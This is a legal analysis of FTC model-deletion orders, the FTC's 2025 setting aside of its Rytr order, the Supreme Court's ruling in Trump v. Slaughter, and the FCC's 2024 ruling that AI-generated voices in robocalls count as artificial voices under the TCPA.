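The commission has not used the remedy consistently either. On 31 May 2023, the day it announced the Ring case, it also charged Ring's parent, Amazon, with unlawfully keeping recordings of children's voices and using them to train its Alexa speech recognition. Amazon had to delete recordings and could not use them for new models or improvements, but it kept the models it already had. A company fighting a deletion order could cite the Alexa case to argue that it was being treated more harshly.

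### How the FTC checks that a model is gone

Everalbum had 90 days to destroy its Affected Work Product and a year to file a compliance report. It also had to keep its managers and employees in compliance for ten years (Willkie, 2021). The report was the only evidence of compliance that outsiders would see. The World Privacy Forum asked the commission to release it, and the commission agreed, subject to redactions for trade secrets (*FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*).

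Paravision's report to the FTC responded to each provision of the order. The company confirmed in January 2022 that it had deleted the models, according to *Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a newsletter from the law firm Mintz. The report proves only that Paravision told the FTC this, though the newsletter treats it as proof that FTC orders have led companies to destroy algorithms. FTC orders usually require sworn reports and let the commission demand records and interview employees, and a company that lies risks fines for breaking the order and prosecution for perjury. But an inspector who finds no copy of a model on a company's servers cannot be sure that none exists elsewhere, because a trained model is a set of files that can be copied.

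Even an honest company may have trouble deciding what to delete. Wilf-Townsend points out that an existing model can help train the next one, for instance by generating artificial images. A company might delete a face recognition model trained on users' photos but keep a second model trained on the first one's output. The second model has never processed those photos, though much of its ability comes from them. The definition in the Everalbum order does not make clear whether the company developed such a model "in part using" the data.

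### Deletion after *AMG*

FTC officials had been calling model deletion "algorithmic disgorgement", so *AMG* seemed to threaten that remedy. Wilf-Townsend argues that deletion involves no payment and stops a company from using the model in future, whereas *AMG* concerned money for past conduct and did not restrict forward-looking injunctions.

He also thinks "disgorgement" is the wrong name. Disgorgement takes only the wrongdoer's profit, but a deletion order takes the whole model, whatever share of its value came from the unlawful data. Margot Kaminski, a law professor who reviewed his article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, noticed that the misnomer may help the FTC keep the remedy, because the less deletion resembles disgorgement, the less *AMG* applies to it.

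A company's lawyers would cite the commissioners' own statements to argue that deletion is a penalty. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wrote that the Everalbum order required the company to forfeit "the fruits of its deception". Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter and two co-authors wrote that such orders should show companies tempted to train on illicit data that it was "Not worth it". These statements present deletion as a way to take away gains and deter others, which is how the Supreme Court described disgorgement when it classed it as a penalty in *Kokesh v. SEC* (2017). *Kokesh* dealt only with a time limit on lawsuits, but *Equitable Monetary Relief Under the FTC Act*, a law review article, identifies it as a driving force behind later attacks on the FTC's power to recover money. If a court called deletion a penalty, the right to a jury that defeated the SEC in *Jarkesy* might also be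 a problem for the FTC, because its administrative orders involve no jury.

The same article reports that in *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* the federal appeals court in Philadelphia held the FTC strictly to the wording of Section 13(b), which covers only ongoing or imminent conduct. A company that collected data deceptively in 2018 and stopped in 2019 could also argue, then, that Section 13(b) doesn't cover its conduct. The FTC would have to reply that using the model continues the violation or makes a new one likely.

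Wilf-Townsend is probably right about the money. The FTC lost *AMG* largely because it was bypassing Section 19, and the FTC Act has no separate provision on deletion for it to bypass. His claim that deletion is forward-looking depends more on the model. Large language models can reproduce parts of their training data, sometimes including names and addresses. Researchers at Google extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages from ChatGPT. Destroying such a model protects people from future disclosures. It is harder to say how continued use of a face recognition model hurts the people whose photos it was trained on if it cannot reproduce those photos. The FTC has never had to explain this in court.

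Kaminski suspects that the commissioners were building a replacement for the monetary remedies they lost in *AMG*. Her view would help a company challenging a deletion order, but the dates only partly support it. The FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica's algorithms deleted in 2019 and announced the Everalbum settlement in January 2021, three months before *AMG*. Most of the later orders came after that decision.

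### The reasonable-relation test

The FTC can also order deletion in its own proceedings, as it did in the Cambridge Analytica case. Its power in those proceedings comes from another clause of Section 5, which requires the commission to order a company that has broken the law to "cease and desist" from the unlawful practice. Slaughter based model deletion on the commission's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. That standard is close to the test the Supreme Court applied in *Jacob Siegel Co. v. FTC* (1946), which held that courts should leave the choice of remedy to the commission unless the remedy has no reasonable relation to the unlawful practice.

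Jacob Siegel sold coats under the name Alpacuna. The commission found that the name misled some buyers into thinking the cloth contained vicuña, an expensive South American wool, and ordered the company to stop using the name. The Supreme Court accepted the finding but sent the case back because a trade name is a valuable asset and the commission had not properly considered whether a few explanatory words next to the name would have ended the deception.

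The decision is a very strong precedent for a company that wants to save its model. The FTC can still order the destruction of a valuable asset, but it must first consider milder measures. The published orders do not compare deletion with milder measures, because companies that settle do not ask for that comparison.

Two appeals court decisions from the 1970s show how far a cease-and-desist order can go beyond telling a company to stop. In 1977 the federal appeals court in Washington largely upheld an order that made the manufacturer of Listerine correct its old claims that the mouthwash prevented colds, reasoning that people would go on believing the claims after the advertisements stopped. Similar reasoning supports a deletion order if the model goes on exposing people's data after the company stops collecting it. But in *Heater v. FTC* (1974) the federal appeals court in California refused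 to let the commission use a cease-and-desist order to make a company refund its customers, because a refund repairs past harm. If the reason for deletion is that a company should not keep what it gained, the order looks more like the refund in *Heater* than the Listerine correction.

A closer comparison is a 1968 decision in which the appeals court in Cincinnati upheld an FTC order against the drug maker Pfizer. The commission had found that Pfizer misled the Patent Office to obtain its patent on the antibiotic tetracycline, and had ordered it to license the patent to competitors for a reasonable royalty. So an FTC order can cover an asset that a company acquired through the violation itself. However, Pfizer kept its patent and received royalties, while Everalbum had to delete its models.

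*Loper Bright* probably doesn't change the reasonable-relation test, because the test concerns a choice that Congress left to the commission. But judges would now decide for themselves whether "cease and desist" can mean "destroy." A company would point to the Copyright Act, which expressly allows courts to order the "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of articles used to make unlawful copies. *The New York Times* relies on that provision in asking a court to destroy OpenAI's models. The FTC Act has no such provision, and courts often infer from a difference like this that Congress left a power out on purpose. The commission's best reply is the Listerine case, where a court let it order corrective advertising even though the FTC Act does not mention that either.

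### LabMD and orders that are too vague

In 2018 the FTC lost a case about the wording of a remedy. A billing manager at LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, had installed a file-sharing program on a work computer, which exposed a file with personal information about 9,300 patients. The commission found LabMD's security inadequate and ordered it to set up a comprehensive security programme "reasonably designed" to protect such data.

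The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, vacated the order in *LabMD v. FTC* because it did not prohibit any particular conduct. The court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD had broken the law. The judges imagined the FTC complaining in court that LabMD's programme lacked some safeguard. Experts would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed it, and the judge would have no text to decide the question by. The court reasoned that a company should not face fines or contempt under such an order.

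Most deletion orders would pass this test because they identify a body of data and require the company to destroy the models it developed with that data. In a later dispute, the judge would decide two factual questions, whether the company used the data to make this model and whether it still has the model. Some orders contain less certain terms. The Cambridge Analytica order covered any "information or work product" that originated partly from the data, which might include a sales presentation. It is unclear whether Everalbum's narrower definition covers a second model trained on the first one's output. Ring's exception for deletion that is "technically infeasible" could lead to the same kind of dispute between experts that worried the judges in *LabMD*, though the exception is meant to benefit the company.

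*LabMD* binds courts in only three states, but a company can ask for review of an FTC order in any circuit where it does business or where the practice at issue took place. A company with a national app could therefore take its challenge to the Eleventh Circuit, where *LabMD* is binding.

### Two models and 1 percent of the data

Suppose two companies each own a model worth $100 million. Company A trained a language model on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It bought 100 billion of these, or 1 percent, from a data broker as lawfully collected chat messages, but they came from an app that had promised to keep the messages private. Company B trained a face recognition model on 10 million photos. It took 9 million of these, or 90 percent, from customers after telling them it would not.

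Under the wording the FTC has used, both companies lose their models and each is $100 million worse off. Wilf-Townsend calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. It would apply equally if company A had used one unlawful 500-word blog post.

Wilf-Townsend would have a court first ask roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If value were proportional to the amount of data, the figure would be $1 million for company A and $90 million for company B. Deletion would cost A a hundred times what it gained from the violation, and B about 1.1 times. For B, the court could stop there and find deletion suitable. Even then, he advises a public agency to take some extra care. A private plaintiff can sell its right to enforce a deletion order, so a valuable model may survive by agreement, but the FTC can hardly take payment for letting a company keep one.

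The court would then consider whether company A was at fault. A relied on the broker's assurance, which counts against deletion. If A's engineers had known where the messages came from and continued anyway, a court might accept a remedy out of proportion to the gain.

The next factor is hardship. Wilf-Townsend compares the problem to a building that stands a few inches over a neighbour's boundary. Courts usually refuse to order demolition if the intrusion is small, removing it would be very expensive and the owner built in good faith. Company A is in a similar position if its model never reveals the messages. But if users can get the model to print a stranger's medical history and nobody can prevent it, the people whose data was used have more at stake, and deletion may be right even at a ratio of a hundred to one.

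Finally, the court would look at alternatives. Company A might filter the model's answers, train it further to avoid the messages, or apply machine unlearning, which alters a finished model to remove the influence of particular data. If such measures cost $2 million and stopped nearly all disclosures, destroying a $100 million model would be hard to justify. The court could also require Company A to leave the messages out of the training data for its next model.

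How well those alternatives work is disputed. Wilf-Townsend cites tests in which unlearning methods failed to prevent privacy leaks and made models worse at other tasks. The University of Maryland's *UMD Team Develops Precise Undo Button for AI Memory* reports a newer method that uses saved training states to erase selected information while preserving a model's general abilities. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that even perfect unlearning would not help a developer legally, because the violation was complete when the developer copied the data, and the gain may persist in the model. They are writing mainly about copyright. How much their objection matters for the FTC depends on the purpose of the remedy, because a filter that works can protect the people in the data but leaves the company with its gain.

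The percentages also make the example easier than many real cases. Suppose a third company adapted a free general-purpose model with a small set of unlawfully obtained medical scans. The scans might make up 0.01 percent of the data behind the product but be the only reason a hospital would buy it. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges that such cases need care but thinks courts can handle them, as they handle difficult valuations in disgorgement cases. Kaminski is less sure. Deletion is attractive partly because nobody has to put a price on privacy or data, and Wilf-Townsend's test would again require some of that valuation.

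### Deletion for bad data and recall for harmful use

Lee, who teaches law at George Washington University, thinks the term "algorithmic disgorgement" covers two remedies. Data-based disgorgement applies when a company broke the law in making a model, usually by collecting the training data unlawfully. It follows the principle that nobody should profit from their own wrong, and it applies whether or not the finished model is dangerous. Use-based disgorgement applies when a model harms people in operation, even if the company built it lawfully. She compares it to a product recall, which is meant to get a hazard off the market and doesn't require proof that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

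A mother who blames a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide sued the company and asked the court to order it to delete the model. She argued that the company had trained the model on her son's private data and that the product was dangerous to use.

Rite Aid belongs with the recalls because the FTC accused it of using face recognition without adequate safeguards. The pharmacy chain bought systems from two vendors and loaded them with pictures of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When a camera matched a customer to a picture, employees received an alert. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy, controlled picture quality, trained its staff properly or tracked false matches. The system matched a Black woman to an entry described as "a white lady with blonde hair", and a single face set off alerts in California, Michigan and New York within 24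 hours. The complaint did not allege that Rite Aid had collected the pictures unlawfully.

The deletion clause was nevertheless based on the data, so Lee describes the case as a mix of both kinds. Rite Aid had to destroy the photos and videos and any models derived from them, and tell third parties that had received the images to do the same. It did not have to destroy the vendors' face recognition models, which had produced the false matches, unless someone had used the images to train them further. Rite Aid might therefore not have had to destroy any models. The protection for customers came mainly from a separate term that barred Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years.

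This mismatch would matter under the reasonable-relation test, because a ban on face recognition is obviously related to using it carelessly, while destroying every model made with the pictures is less closely related, particularly if the model does something harmless. The order to notify third parties would be harder still to enforce, since the vendors were not parties to the settlement and Rite Aid could only ask them to comply.

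Lee argues that because companies build AI products out of one another's parts, a business that misuses a model may not own it. Deleting the model may then barely affect that business, but could harm other customers who use it properly. Product recalls range from a warning label or a repair to stopping sales and paying refunds, and she would like AI remedies to have a similar range. The FTC can include some of these measures in an injunction or an order. But the FTC Act has no recall provision, whereas Congress has expressly authorized the FDA to order recalls of medical devices.

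### The order most likely to survive in court

The FTC's strongest case for deleting a model would involve children's data, because there it can use Section 19 as well as Section 13(b). Section 19 lets a judge grant the relief "necessary to redress injury to consumers", and its list of examples, which includes refunds, is expressly not exhaustive. The FTC could argue that deleting a model that still contains a child's data redresses an injury. In a case like Kurbo's or Edmodo's, it would not have to base the whole remedy on the word "injunction" or the phrase "cease and desist". Because Section 19 bans punitive damages, the commission would need to avoid describing deletion as a way to make an example of a company.

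The wording should be narrower than Everalbum's. An order that named the models, or covered only those that reveal the unlawful data or get most of their value from it, would meet the objections in both *Siegel* and *LabMD*. The order would be easier to defend if the commission had evidence that filtering, unlearning or retraining would not work, and if the company could keep a model by proving that one of them would. Company B's face recognition model would probably fall under such an order. Company A's language model would probably not, unless it was revealing people's messages.

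The other extreme is an order to destroy a leading general-purpose model because of a trace of unlawful data. The company would have strong reasons to litigate, and the damage to businesses that depend on the model would weigh against the FTC when a judge considered the public interest. Such an order might also come closer to raising a major question than the commission's action against a photo app. The language in the FTC's settlements would permit such an order, and a court that reviewed one might reject the remedy in terms broad enough to undermine the narrower version too.

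### The FTC's retreat in 2026

The FTC may move away from deletion orders before a court rules on them. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, report that Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference on 30 March that deleting data and algorithms is among what "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem".

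On the same day, the FTC released a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive handling of users' data. The settlement, which is subject to the court's approval, bars the companies from misrepresenting how they collect and use data or what their privacy controls do. It does not require them to pay anything or to delete any data or models. The FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require any deletion either, even though the commission's legal position is strongest in children's cases.

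Two settlements and one commissioner's remarks do not amount to a formal policy, and Hughes and Whitford do not describe any model that OkCupid or Disney had trained on the data. The FTC has also used the remedy under presidents of both parties. It introduced the remedy in 2019 under Joseph Simons, a chairman appointed by President Trump, and used it more under President Biden's chair, Lina Khan. Meador's condition that a remedy should solve the problem would still allow deletion of a model that exposes private data. Deletion would be harder to justify under that condition if its only aim were to deprive a company of its gains.

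The change affects future cases more than finished ones. A later commission cannot restore a model that a company has deleted, although the company may train a new one on lawful data. Continuing duties, such as reporting and limits on data use, are easier to lift because the FTC can reopen an order and release the company from them.

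## The Rytr order and how an agency can undo its own remedy

The FTC has already released one AI company, Rytr, from its order entirely. Rytr sells a subscription service that uses generative AI to draft text. In December 2024 the commission banned it from offering a tool for writing reviews. Two commissioners cancelled the ban a year later, and no court had examined it by then.

### The case against a review-writing tool

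Rytr's "Testimonial & Review" tool turned a few words from a subscriber into a detailed review that sounded as if a customer had written it. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the FTC alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a single month. The commission published its complaint on 25 September 2024 as part of Operation AI Comply. It did not accuse Rytr of writing or posting false reviews itself, so it needed another basis for a Section 5 claim.

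The FTC based its case against Rytr on two legal theories. The first was "means and instrumentalities", under which a business breaks the law if it gives others the means to mislead the public. The second was unfairness. The FTC argued that Rytr's tool would flood the market with fake reviews and had "no or de minimis legitimate use".

Rytr settled without admitting liability. The consent order of 16 December 2024 barred it from offering any service dedicated to, or promoted for, generating reviews or testimonials. The vote was three to two, with the Republican commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. Ferguson wrote that the majority's theory would also condemn makers of pencils, printers or word processors, since somebody might use them for a false advertisement. He thought it risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle".

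### The cancellation

President Trump made Ferguson chairman in January 2025. Three days after taking office, Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI, which led to the AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, the White House told the FTC to review the investigations it had opened under President Biden. DiResta quotes the plan as extending the review to "all FTC final orders, consent decrees, and injunctions" and directing the FTC to seek to modify or set aside any that "unduly burden AI innovation". The legal blog Inside Privacy describes the Rytr decision as the first FTC action to implement the plan.

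By December 2025 the five-seat commission had two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador. On 22 December they voted 2–0 to set the Rytr order aside, and gave two grounds in the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*.

The first ground was that the complaint had not described a violation. Courts and the commission have applied the means-and-instrumentalities theory when a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, when a product is deceptive in itself, and when a supplier knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to deceive. Ferguson and Meador thought Rytr's case fit none of these situations. The 2024 complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any deceptive use, or even that anyone had published the reviews. They thought the unfairness claim failed because the FTC had not alleged facts showing a likely injury to consumers, and because its own description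 of the tool included a legitimate use, drafting a review that the user could then edit.

The gap about publication is real, and a court might well have dismissed the complaint because of it. But it is hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate ten thousand reviews in a month, and a company whose records show this arguably has reason to know the reviews are fake. The two commissioners mentioned only "hundreds or even thousands" of reviews. In a contested case, the FTC could have tried to show that the reviews had appeared online. Because Rytr settled, the FTC did not have to, and a later commission had no findings of fact to explain away.

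The second ground was that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. When the FTC considers setting aside an order in the public interest, it weighs the need for the change against the need to keep the order. Ferguson and Meador saw no need to keep this one because they reasoned that an order that corrects no violation protects nobody. Their second ground therefore depends heavily on their first. If Rytr did break the law, giving up one of its many products is a modest burden, and the commission could have narrowed the order instead of setting it aside, for example by letting Rytr offer the tool with a cap on reviews per subscriber.

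Bensur (2026), in *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, finds it unclear whether the president meant his January order to reach existing consent orders. The July plan expressly mentions them, so that doubt matters less. But neither document could change the FTC Act, so the commissioners still needed authority under the Act to cancel a final order.

### The power to reopen an order

Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the commission alter or set aside its own orders "whenever in the opinion of the Commission" facts or law have changed enough to require it, or "if the public interest shall so require". The company is entitled to notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Under the commission's rules, the FTC sends the company an "order to show cause", which sets out the proposed change and the reasons for it, and the company has 30 days to answer. If the answer raises no factual dispute, the commissioners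 can decide from the written filings. Rytr agreed to the cancellation and waived these steps.

Because Ferguson and Meador relied on the public interest, they did not have to show that anything about Rytr or the law had changed since 2024. *Loper Bright* would be of little help to someone challenging their decision, because the words "in the opinion of the Commission" leave the judgment about the public interest to the agency.

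The FTC's administrative orders in consumer cases normally last 20 years. Rytr's would have run until December 2044, through five presidential elections, but it lasted 371 days.

An order that a federal judge has entered is harder to end. In 2019 Musical.ly, the app that became TikTok, paid $5.7 million to settle FTC allegations that it had collected children's data without their parents' consent, and accepted a court decree with reporting and record-keeping duties until 2029. In August 2026 TikTok agreed to pay $300 million to settle a later children's privacy case, plus another $100 million if the court ended the 2019 decree. Judge George Wu of the federal court in Los Angeles was unwilling to end it, and wrote that without more detail he could not determine that the deal "constitutes a durable remedy" (Shepardson, *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement*, 2026).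 He rejected the settlement on 21 September (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects FTC-TikTok Settlement Over Children's Privacy*, 2026). He said the Justice Department had given him no information about why he should end the decree (Law360, *'So What?': Judge Pans DOJ Bid To End TikTok Consent Decree*).

Federal courts issued the judgment against Ascend and the deletion orders against Kurbo, Ring, Edmodo and Rite Aid, so the FTC would need a judge's agreement to end them early. The FTC could cancel its administrative orders against Everalbum, Avast and DoNotPay on its own, as it did with Rytr's, though Ferguson and Meador cited the DoNotPay order as an example of enforcement they intend to continue. A judge can refuse to end a court order but has little power to make the government check whether the company is obeying it.

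### Meta and the attempt to tighten an order

The FTC can use the same power to make an order stricter. In 2012 it imposed a privacy order on Facebook, now Meta. In 2020, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Meta paid $5 billion and accepted a stricter order that required new privacy oversight and independent assessments. Judge Timothy Kelly of the federal court in Washington approved the settlement.

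In May 2023 the commission voted 3–0 to propose a third version. It would have barred Meta from using under-18s' data for targeted advertising or to improve its algorithms, and from launching new products until an assessor confirmed that its privacy programme had no weaknesses. The FTC alleged that an assessor had found gaps in the programme, and that coding errors in Messenger Kids had let some children talk to people their parents had not approved. Yuan and Swift (2026) write in *US FTC fights Meta's fresh attempt to stop reopening* that the outcome could also be a ban on training AI with minors' data.

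Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya voted for the proposal but questioned whether the limits on minors' data were sufficiently related to the violations behind the earlier orders, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from "Monetizing" Minors' Data*. His doubt resembles the reasonable-relation test from *Jacob Siegel*, and Meta would probably raise it on appeal if the commission adopted the ban. So far, though, Meta has mostly disputed whether the commission may hold the proceeding at all.

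Meta's lawyers argue that the FTC cannot rewrite a settlement without a clause allowing it, and that only Judge Kelly can change a judgment he approved. In the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority*, issued in January 2025, the commissioners rejected the attack on their statutory power and held that Section 5(b) covers consent orders. In the courts, Meta has had mixed results:

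- In November 2023 Kelly ruled that he had kept no authority over the settlement, because the FTC's order was only an exhibit to his judgment.
- In March 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to pause the FTC's proceeding in a separate suit, in which Meta argued that the proceeding was unconstitutional. Fortune (2024) reported the court's view that none of Meta's five claims was likely to succeed.
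- In May 2025 the same appeals court reversed Kelly's ruling and told him to consider Meta's arguments about the settlement.

Meta then asked Kelly for an injunction. MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data* quotes Meta's claim that the FTC's proceeding deprives it of "the forum for which it bargained". The government answered in April 2026 that Meta knew when it settled that the FTC Act allows the commission to modify its own orders, with review by an appeals court afterwards. Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reports that on 12 November 2026, with the dispute still before Kelly, Meta's lawyer told him that his court alone controls the settlement. The limits on minors' data have not taken effect, more than three years after the FTC proposed them.

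The Trump administration is thus defending a proceeding that Lina Khan's commission began, along with the power that Ferguson used to reopen the Rytr order. If Kelly sides with Meta, the commission could no longer tighten or relax orders tied to a court judgment without the judge's approval. Purely administrative orders like Rytr's would probably stay as easy to reopen as before.

### Who could challenge a withdrawal

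Meta has been able to fight for years because the order binds it. People who benefit from an order are in a much weaker position. The FTC Act lets a party appeal an order to stop doing something, but a withdrawal doesn't order anyone to do that. Consumers cannot sue under Section 5 themselves. To sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, they would need an injury traceable to the withdrawal, and someone misled by a fake restaurant review will rarely know what software wrote it.

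A review website that pays staff to remove fakes might have a better claim. The FTC would cite *Heckler v. Chaney*, which usually shields decisions not to enforce the law from court review. The website could reply that cancelling a final order, with written reasons, is a more formal act than declining to bring a case. If a judge agreed, the website would still have to show that the commissioners' view of the public interest was unreasonable.

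The public had a chance to comment on the Rytr settlement in 2024, but Ferguson and Meador cancelled the order without asking for comments. Justice Department antitrust settlements get more scrutiny under the Tunney Act, which requires the department to respond to public comments and a judge to decide whether the settlement is in the public interest. The American Antitrust Institute's *The FTC After Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) reports a debate at an August conference about extending the act to the FTC. Jon Leibowitz, a former FTC chairman, supported the extension, at least while the commission is not bipartisan. Andrew Gavil, a law professor, warned that if judges could also review decisions not to bring a case, agencies might avoid enforcement altogether. Bilal Sayyed, a former head of the FTC's policy planning office, thought the Tunney Act itself might be unconstitutional.

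State attorneys general can still sue over fake reviews under their own consumer laws, since the FTC's withdrawal does not bind them. Such suits may be the main legal risk left for a company like Rytr.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Ferguson and Meador had no Democratic colleagues to dissent in the Rytr case because President Trump had dismissed Bedoya and Rebecca Slaughter, a leading advocate of model deletion, in March 2025. The FTC Act allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told the two commissioners that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and a district judge ordered her reinstatement, but the Supreme Court suspended that order and took the case.

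On 29 June 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the restriction on dismissal is unconstitutional. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to remove the people who help him do it. He relied on the debates of the First Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

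The obstacle was *Humphrey's Executor*, which had upheld the same restriction in 1935 on the theory that the FTC exercised no executive power. Roberts rejected that theory because the agency enforces some 80 statutes, makes binding rules, judges cases and sues in federal court. The Court overruled what remained of the decision. It treated the Federal Reserve separately, upholding its governors' job protection the same day in *Trump v. Cook*.

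Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Jackson. She pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that Congress has created independent commissions since 1887. She also thought the majority had not explained why its rule should exempt only an agency that sets monetary policy. The ABA Journal quotes her description of the ruling as a "half-baked theory of executive power" and her prediction of chaos.

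The justices decided only the FTC's case, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Little changes for agencies inside the cabinet departments, such as the FDA, because the president could already fire their heads at will.

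### Accountability and instability

Supporters of the ruling can make a good case from Rytr. In 2024, three commissioners whom the president could not dismiss for their policies approved a 20-year ban six weeks after their party lost the presidency. In 2025 the White House published its policy, the commission applied it and explained why, and voters who dislike the result know who is responsible. Sayyed told the conference that he thought *Slaughter* was right as a matter of policy, and that many agencies work well under leaders whom the president can dismiss at will.

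At the conference, Slaughter argued that protected minority commissioners gave a chair a reason to seek compromise, and that actions with bipartisan support tended to last. Maureen Ohlhausen, a Republican who once led the commission, credited the agency's customs more than the legal protection, and said some of those customs had begun to break down under Biden. The Rytr order fits Ohlhausen's account better. The protection was in force in 2024, yet the majority approved the order on a party-line vote, and the commission set it aside soon after the other party took control.

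*Slaughter* probably matters least for orders like Rytr's. A new president could always choose the chair and in time appoint a majority, and three Republicans could have outvoted Slaughter and Bedoya. The decision matters more for orders that commissioners of both parties support but the president, or a company with influence at the White House, wants undone, because the president can now fire commissioners who resist.

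Presidential control could also make remedies harsher. A president could press the FTC to reopen an order against a company that had displeased him and add conditions. The commission tried to do this to Meta, though for other reasons. Courts would still be a check. Tom Dahdouh, a former FTC official, told the conference that a court had found the commission violated the First Amendment in pursuing Media Matters, a media watchdog group.

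Congress cannot easily take back the powers it gave the commission. Justice Gorsuch suggested in a concurring opinion that Congress might never have granted agencies so much authority if it had known that presidents would control them, and that a president would probably veto any attempt to reclaim it. The Congressional Research Service thinks Congress could instead regulate how commissions decide, for example by requiring more than a simple majority. A requirement of four votes would have blocked the withdrawal of the Rytr order, because only two commissioners were in office, but it would also have blocked the order itself, which passed with three votes.

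## The FCC's ruling on AI-generated voices in phone calls

In February 2024 the FCC ruled that the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 covers calls made with AI-generated voices. The act lets people who receive unwanted automated calls sue the caller themselves, so they depend less on an agency. By contrast, nobody else could enforce the FTC's order against Rytr once the agency had cancelled it.

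### What the ruling requires

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act (47 U.S.C. § 227) requires callers to have the "prior express consent of the called party" before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in calls to cellphones, hospital rooms or emergency lines, except in an emergency. A separate clause restricts calls to home lines that use such a voice "to deliver a message". Congress did not define "artificial" or "prerecorded voice".

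In November 2023 the FCC asked for comments on AI in phone calls, and 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated human voice as artificial. It did so in a declaratory ruling, a formal statement of what existing law means. The ruling, *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024), classifies AI voices as artificial "because a person is not speaking them". All five commissioners, including Brendan Carr, now the chairman, voted for it, and no commenter had opposed its conclusions.

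A caller that uses an AI voice therefore needs prior consent, which must be in writing if the call advertises or sells something. The message must begin by identifying who is responsible for it, and a sales message must offer a way to stop further calls. The FCC also rejected any exception for technology claimed to be equivalent to a live agent. The headline of the FCC's announcement (FCC, 2024) overstates the ruling by saying that it makes AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. A pharmacy can still use an AI voice to call customers who have consented, and the FCC's rules exempt a limited number of noncommercial calls to home lines.

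Anyone who receives an unlawful call can sue to stop the caller and claim $500 per violation, or their actual loss if that is greater. A judge can triple the amount if the caller broke the law knowingly or wilfully. State attorneys general can also sue.

### The fake Biden calls in New Hampshire

In January 2024, days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, nearly 10,000 voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their votes for November. According to the National Law Review's *New Hampshire Deepfake Scandal TCPA Lawsuit* (2025), the political consultant Steve Kramer had made the recording with AI. Kramer had been working with Dean Phillips, one of Biden's challengers.

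In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for the calls, the full amount it had proposed. It also proposed a $2 million fine for the carrier, Lingo Telecom, which settled for $1 million. Neither penalty depended on the AI-voice ruling. The FCC fined Kramer for disguising the calls' origin with a caller ID that showed the number of a well-known local Democrat. It accused Lingo of vouching for that caller ID without checking it properly. Under *FCC v. AT&T*, Kramer can refuse to pay unless the Justice Department sues him.

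The 1991 act probably covered the calls even without the ruling. Kramer's message was a recording, and "prerecorded voice" describes a recording whether a person or a machine produced the sound. In 2023 the FCC used the same act to fine two other political operatives $5,134,000 over 2020 robocalls meant to discourage people from voting. The AI ruling matters more for systems that generate speech during the call. They play no recording, so the caller's liability depends on whether the voice counts as "artificial".

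Voters and the League of Women Voters also sued Kramer and the companies that allegedly helped him send the calls. In early 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the claims against the companies. If every recipient had a valid claim, damages at $500 a call would total almost $5 million, close to the FCC's fine, or almost $15 million if the judge tripled them. These totals are upper limits, because few people sue over one phone call unless lawyers organize a class action.

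### Reading "artificial" without deference

Under the *Loper Bright* rule, a judge would ask what "an artificial or prerecorded voice" meant to an ordinary reader in 1991. Something is artificial if people made it to imitate something natural, which describes a synthetic voice very well. The word "or" also supports the FCC's reading. If "artificial" covered only recordings, it would add nothing to "prerecorded," so it must also cover speech that a machine produces without playing back a recording. Companies were selling speech synthesizers in the 1980s, so Congress was regulating a product it could have known about, and modern systems do the same thing better.

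The other evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. When Congress passed the act, it found that people consider automated calls a nuisance "regardless of the content or the initiator of the message". In *Trim v. Reward Zone USA* (2023), the federal appeals court in California described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". The case concerned text messages, so the description does not bind later courts, but it shows how judges understood the phrase before the FCC ruled.

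Courts would still give the FCC's view some weight under *Skidmore* because it is consistent with an earlier ruling. In 2020 the commission decided that the act covers "soundboard" calls, in which a live agent chooses recorded clips to play to the customer. The major questions doctrine is unlikely to apply, because the FCC has had authority over automated calls since 1991 and companies can still use AI voices with consent or have a person make the call.

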